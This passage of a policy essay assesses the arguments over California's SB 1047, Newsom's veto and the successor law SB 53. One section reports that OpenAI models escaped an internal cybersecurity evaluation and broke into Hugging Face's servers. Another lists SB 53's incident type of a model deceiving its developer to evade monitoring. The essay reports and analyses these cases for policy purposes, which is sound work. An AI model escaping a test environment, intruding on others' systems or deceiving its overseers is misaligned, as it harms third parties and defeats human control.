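Wiener answered that a company had no duties under the bill unless it spent $100 million training a model or used a huge amount of computing to fine-tune one. Ramaswamy replied that early-stage startups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs. As evidence, he cited the many startups, including several that a16z had funded, that had raised more than that from investors. But raising $100 million is different from spending it on computing for one model. Lovely responded to the firm's talk of defending "little tech" by arguing that a startup that did spend that much could presumably afford a safety plan. Lovely also pointed out that a16z had invested in OpenAI and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board.

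Midha asked whether the $100 million would include salaries, data or earlier training runs, and said small teams would struggle to work it out. The bill already specified that only computing costs counted, at average cloud prices.

Ramaswamy's strongest argument concerned fine-tuning. The $100 million test didn't apply to someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and in early August the bill had no other cost test for fine-tuning. Such a run would have cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, so the rule didn't yet threaten ordinary startups. But from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, with no minimum cost to protect small firms. Brookings listed a16z's complaint about fine-tuning as a misrepresentation of the bill, which seems too harsh on this point. The August amendments fixed the problem by adding a $10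 million minimum that no agency could change.

Ramaswamy overstated the bill's reach when he wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill put its duties on developers, and a startup that made a small change to someone else's model didn't count as one, so the original developer remained responsible.

| What someone did | Who had the duties before the August amendments | Who had them afterward |
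|---|---|---|
| Trained a new model above both thresholds | The company that trained it | The company that trained it |
| Fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | The fine-tuner, whatever the cost | The fine-tuner, if the computing cost more than $10 million |
| Fine-tuned a covered model with less computing | The original developer | The original developer |
| Built a covered model into other software | The original developer | The original developer |

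His forecast that the bill would cover more models also rested on a mistake. He wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and that the number covered would probably triple within a year. Those models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Because their developers had trained them from scratch, the relevant threshold was 10^26 operations. None of the three exceeded it, so the bill would not have covered them.

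Ramaswamy had good evidence that training runs were growing by a factor of about four a year. At that rate, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would have a successor above 10^26 within a year. This growth would have brought the leading laboratories under the bill, as Wiener intended, but not small firms unless they also spent $100 million. Ramaswamy also appealed to Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, but because the bill set a minimum cost, cheaper computing would mean that fewer models of a given size qualified.

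Midha made a similar mistake. He said that as algorithms improved, models would match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations while using far less computing, and concluded that the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models." But a model that needs less computing is more likely to fall below the threshold.

Both men compared the bill to old limits on computer speed. The podcast's interviewer said that a Macintosh G4 would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters, and Midha called this "a great historical example." US export controls once restricted computers by how many operations they could perform per second, whereas SB 1047 counted the total operations used to train a model. The G4 performed roughly a billion operations per second, so it would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26. Ramaswamy's example was the iPhone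 14, which can perform 15.8 trillion operations per second and would need about 200,000 years. Sinofsky's spreadsheet example makes the same underlying point, that fixed numbers go out of date, without confusing a limit on speed with a limit on total operations.

After August, the only thing startups had good reason to worry about was the models they built on. Ramaswamy warned that they could suddenly lose access to a model if a court ordered its developer to shut it down. That could have happened, but a startup that rents access to a model already risks losing it if the supplier withdraws it.

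### What happened once weights were public

Wiener wrote on 1 July that the bill was now "crystal clear" that nobody had to shut down a model that had left their possession. But the June wording was still ambiguous. Ramaswamy noticed the ambiguity and argued that the shutdown duty also covered released models.

An earlier draft had limited the shutdown duty to computers controlled by the developer or a cluster operator. The committee that rewrote it was trying to simplify it. In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model itself. A court would probably have followed that explanation, but open-source developers had reason to want the limit in the bill's text, and the August amendments put it there.

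Ramaswamy's other objections to a shutdown capability were less convincing. He compared it to a backdoor in encryption that hackers could exploit, but developers can turn off their own servers without a backdoor in the model. He also thought that developers of every size would have to install a shutdown capability because they couldn't know before training whether a model would be covered. But a company about to spend $100 million on computing has surely estimated the cost.

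Responsibility for modified models was a more serious problem. Midha compared holding developers responsible for them to "holding car manufacturers liable for every accident" involving a modified car. According to Brookings, the 16 May version allowed someone to alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over any liability. The June version moved responsibility to whoever made the changes once they used 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed for a covered model.

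The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much additional training. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote in its analysis. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's documentation suggested that fine-tuning on only about 200,000 tokens, roughly one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behavior. Someone other than the developer could therefore alter a model long before becoming responsible for it.

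The August amendments helped but didn't move that line. Under them, developers had to take reasonable care and were responsible only for harm that their own model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin explained that the original developer wouldn't be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch. After this change, Midha's car comparison no longer worked well. Still, a company planning to publish its weights would have had to consider what strangers might do to them, and it couldn't have fixed a mistake after release. Ramaswamy had complained that the bill gave open-source developers no real protection, only advisers and the possibility of tax credits. The $10 million minimum did protect people who fine-tuned open models, but not the companies that published them.

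Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, was the best-known academic to oppose the bill. She wrote in a Fortune op-ed that its "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community." Lovely reported that the op-ed didn't disclose a16z's recent investment in her AI startup. Readers should have been told, but the investment doesn't make her wrong, and the shutdown clause was still ambiguous when she wrote, before the August amendments. Both the congressional Democrats and Nancy Pelosi cited her op-ed in opposing the bill.

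Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill and predicted that AI startups would "just die" without open models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the technology. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he wrote, and its maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. His argument works well for motors because they contribute little to a bomb's danger, but SB 1047 was about models that might supply the crucial part of an attack. Astral Codex Ten doubted that terrorists who fine-tuned such a model would comply with California's rules on applications.

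Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. In August they joined the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter arguing that severe risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades." The researchers disagreed mostly about how soon such dangers might arrive and how valuable open models were, and rewording the bill couldn't have settled either question.

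### Where a16z went further than Sinofsky

Much of a16z's case resembles the essay Sinofsky had published the previous autumn. Sinofsky and a16z both argued that computing thresholds go out of date, that compliance costs favor companies with large legal departments, and that existing laws already punish the worst uses of AI. Midha described AI models as "neutral pieces of technology", no different from databases, which is close to the idea behind Sinofsky's story about IBM.

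Sinofsky argued that doctors and architects remain responsible when they use software, and he left open what the software's maker might owe. Midha, by contrast, demanded zero liability for model developers. That would have removed some of the liability they already had, whereas a veto of SB 1047 would have left negligence law in place.

Ramaswamy also made constitutional arguments that don't appear in Sinofsky's essay. He claimed that the bill would burden interstate commerce far more than it would benefit California, and federal courts can strike down a state law for that reason. He cited a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork to show that most of the justices still accept this test. But California won that case and kept its ban on selling meat from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of them. The precedent wasn't encouraging for a16z, though a challenge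 to SB 1047 might have gone differently.

He also argued that the bill did not require any connection to California. Wiener had assured the two firms that it applied to developers "doing business in California", but the definition of a developer did not include that condition, even in the final version. Ramaswamy reasoned that courts would therefore confine the law to conduct inside the state and that companies could avoid it by moving away. That is plausible for a model trained in Texas and never offered to Californians, but a company that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would still have been releasing its model in California.

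## Newsom's veto and the evidence since

### Size, cost and use

In his veto letter, Newsom (2024) asked whether a law should regulate AI models based on the cost and amount of computing used to build them, as SB 1047 did, or on their actual risks. He objected that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

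Sinofsky had attacked compute thresholds because he expected fixed numbers to go out of date and get in the way of ordinary engineering, whereas Newsom worried that dangerous models would fall below them. Newsom's criticism is more serious, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. But it is an argument for a broader law, and legislators could have answered it by dropping the $100 million floor or by adding a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, as President Biden's order did. a16z would presumably have fought either change. Newsom proposed neither, and in the same passage he warned that the bill might curtail innovation. Senator Scott Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, that the governor had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing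 too much.

The worry about false security applies to any law that covers only part of a problem. Regulators inspect airliners more strictly than private planes, and hardly anyone concludes from this that private planes are safe. The likelier danger was that legislators would consider the job done. But without the bill, the public had only the companies' voluntary commitments, which, as Wiener pointed out, nobody could enforce.

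Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He thought it would impose stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The policy staff at a16z take a similar position, arguing that AI rules should target harmful use and leave model development alone.

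Newsom's criteria fit the harms in SB 1047 badly, though they make sense for software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans. Someone at home asking a chatbot how to spread a pathogen is not working in a high-risk environment, handling sensitive data or making a critical decision about anyone. Newsom's point about basic functions was also weaker than it sounds. The bill attached its duties to the model, so a developer would have run the same tests whether its customers summarized emails or managed a power station.

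In a commentary on the veto, Mowshowitz argued that if developers are allowed to build such systems unsafely, nobody can enforce later restrictions on the users, "let alone on the systems themselves." His argument is fair for models with public weights but overstated for models that a company runs on its own servers.

### Early safeguards and state action

Newsom disagreed with Sinofsky about timing. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

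Newsom also rejected the views that there was "no problem here to solve" and that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. a16z, by contrast, accepts that states may decide how people use AI in schools, hospitals and public spaces, but treats training methods and the conditions for releasing a model as national questions. Newsom did not address the firm's constitutional arguments in his letter.

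Newsom sounded more like Sinofsky when he insisted that any state rules rest on "empirical evidence and science". He praised the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, for developing evidence-based guidance. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" of AI.

But Newsom and Sinofsky wanted different kinds of evidence. Newsom faulted SB 1047 for lacking an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which presumably means measuring what models can do now and projecting what they will soon be able to do. A regulator could act on such a projection before anyone got hurt, whereas Sinofsky was waiting for problems with products already on the market.

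Lack of evidence was an awkward reason to veto SB 1047, because AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and the bill would have made them test their models, keep detailed records and publish redacted audit reports. Wiener said it was "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement shows that experts took the danger seriously, but not that the available tests were good enough to base a release decision on.

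### The campaign's influence on the veto

Newsom didn't mention a16z or any other opponent of the bill in his veto letter. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said the veto showed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry". She was an interested party, and her statement didn't describe any contact that had changed the governor's mind.

After the veto, Newsom named Fei-Fei Li, the bill's best-known academic opponent, to lead a group of researchers who would propose new guardrails, Fortune (2024) reported. a16z was an investor in her startup. The appointment shows that Newsom trusted someone who disliked the bill, but not that she or the firm persuaded him to veto it.

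The overlap between Newsom's letter and a16z's case proves little, because academics and members of Congress had made similar arguments. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. The late objections could mean that Newsom gave in to pressure at the end, or just that he kept his views to himself until the bill reached his desk.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

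Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. The bill drew on the final report of Newsom's working group, published that June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch". The committee analyzed the version of 5 September 2025, which the right-hand column below summarizes.

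| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a redacted copy published | Required and published, with a review every year |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained | No prohibition |
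| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, then 30 percent | $1 million |

SB 53 also kept whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The protections are narrower than those in SB 1047. They cover employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and a late amendment removed contractors.

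SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists the subjects the plan must address, such as security for unreleased model weights and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no standard for how good the plan must be. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has probably complied. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether the plan amounted to reasonable care. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue.

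The new law, SB 53, deals fairly well with a16z's concern for startups. A developer that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million a year has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic supported the bill. The trade group TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, said it would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further.

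But SB 53 barely addresses Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It still selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, and it adds the developer's revenue as a criterion, which is an even weaker indicator of danger. It does not cover small, specialized models either.

Newsom had also written that "adaptability is critical", yet SB 53 is harder to adapt than SB 1047 would have been. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, starting in 2027, and the legislature has to pass them. The main difference between the bill he vetoed and the one he signed is how much they require of developers. His choice makes some sense if, as Samuel Hammond had argued, a crude threshold is tolerable when crossing it mostly means paperwork.

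SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and compliance should be cheap for the leading laboratories. They already publish a "system card", a document describing a new model and its test results, which counts as the law's transparency report if it contains the required information. The extra work is probably mostly legal review, regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and an anonymous channel for employees' complaints. Low costs under SB 53 wouldn't show that SB 1047 would have been cheap, because Wiener left SB 1047's audits and legal exposure over release decisions out of SB 53.

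### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

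The suit may support Sinofsky's argument that existing law is enough, depending on which laws the state relies on. If the claims rest on negligence or consumer protection, the state can at least take a developer to court over what its models did using laws much older than today's AI. If they rest on SB 53, California did need an AI law. The case won't show that the law works unless a court agrees with the state, and any such ruling will come long after the break-in.

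The incident itself is better evidence for people who wanted duties in advance. SB 1047's ban on risky releases wouldn't have covered it, since an internal test is not a release. The bill's duties before training would have mattered more, assuming the models were large enough to be covered. They wouldn't have guaranteed a better result, because OpenAI would have written its own testing plan. It could have overestimated its test environment in that plan too, though an auditor would have had a chance to notice.

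It also counts against rules that apply only to use. No customer misused the models, and OpenAI was testing them, not deploying them in a hospital or a bank. Anjney Midha's proposal to free model developers from liability would have protected OpenAI, whose models did the damage, even though there was no misuser to pursue instead.

SB 53 may not even have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

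- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage could fit only the last of these, and lawyers could argue over whether a cybersecurity test was designed to provoke it. In response to the bill's opponents, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that "actually result in harm." SB 1047 would probably have caught more, because it counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested.

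Sinofsky's side can fairly point out that nobody has linked the break-in to mass casualties, the sort of harm SB 1047 was written to prevent. The break-in gave engineers and legislators a real failure to study, which is how he thinks regulation should begin. By that reasoning, it is now harder to say there is no problem to regulate.

### Sinofsky in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Sinofsky wrote about AI mainly as a tool that people misunderstand. His May essay presented it as the next in a line of tools going back to the typewriter. In June he praised a research paper on the limits of AI reasoning and wrote that "AI is not human" and that treating it as human had been bad for the field. He returned to the subject of government in the summer of 2026 with two essays on state intervention, and published one on security between them.

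The first, *241. Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*, appeared on 23 July. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Truth on the Market, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had said a day earlier that the Chinese company Moonshot built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Sinofsky called recent attempts to get the government involved "short-sighted" and technically weak. In his title, he separates a useful technique from its abuse, much as he separated computers from the crimes people commit with them in his 2023 essay.

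Sinofsky took up security on 30 August in *242. Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, conceding in the subtitle that AI changes the speed and scale of computer security but "not the fundamental nature of the problem." Wiener had made a similar point when defending SB 1047 to KQED. He said the bill concerned harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today" and the question was whether to let large models make them easier.

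The two men drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same premise, and Wiener's seems better. Speed and scale determine how much time defenders have, and a company facing a faster attacker might not have the three years that Microsoft spent on Windows XP.

Sinofsky published *243. Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…* on 29 September 2026, exactly two years after the veto. It returns to the history of encryption. Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, summarized that history in *AI regulation* (2026) as repeated attempts to control a core technology, "followed by abuse of the controls themselves." Neely added that, in his view, the law on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure already covers the harms seen so far.

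In 2023, Sinofsky used encryption mostly to defend open-source developers, and he mainly suspected large companies of seeking rules that favored them. The 2026 essay puts more weight on abuse by the government. The risk of such abuse is a serious objection to letting officials decide who may build or use a model. It is a weaker objection to SB 1047, which gave no official the power to approve releases, and weaker still to SB 53.

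a16z posted its podcast with Sinofsky on 27 July, after news of the break-in was out, under the title *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*. a16z's summary lists familiar themes: the precautionary principle, the benefits of open source and the reach of existing law, along with competition between the United States and China. The "yet" leaves room for rules later, though the firm may have chosen the word. Neither the summary nor the titles and subtitles of the three essays mention SB 1047, SB 53 or the break-in, although an essay on AI security published a month after it may well discuss it.

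Sinofsky's conclusion appears not to have changed since 2023, but one of his reasons has. He argued then that AI was too new for anyone to know which problems would matter. In the subtitle of the security essay, he describes a problem that computer engineers have known for decades. If he is right, regulators also have decades of experience to draw on, which makes it harder to argue that rules on AI security would be premature.
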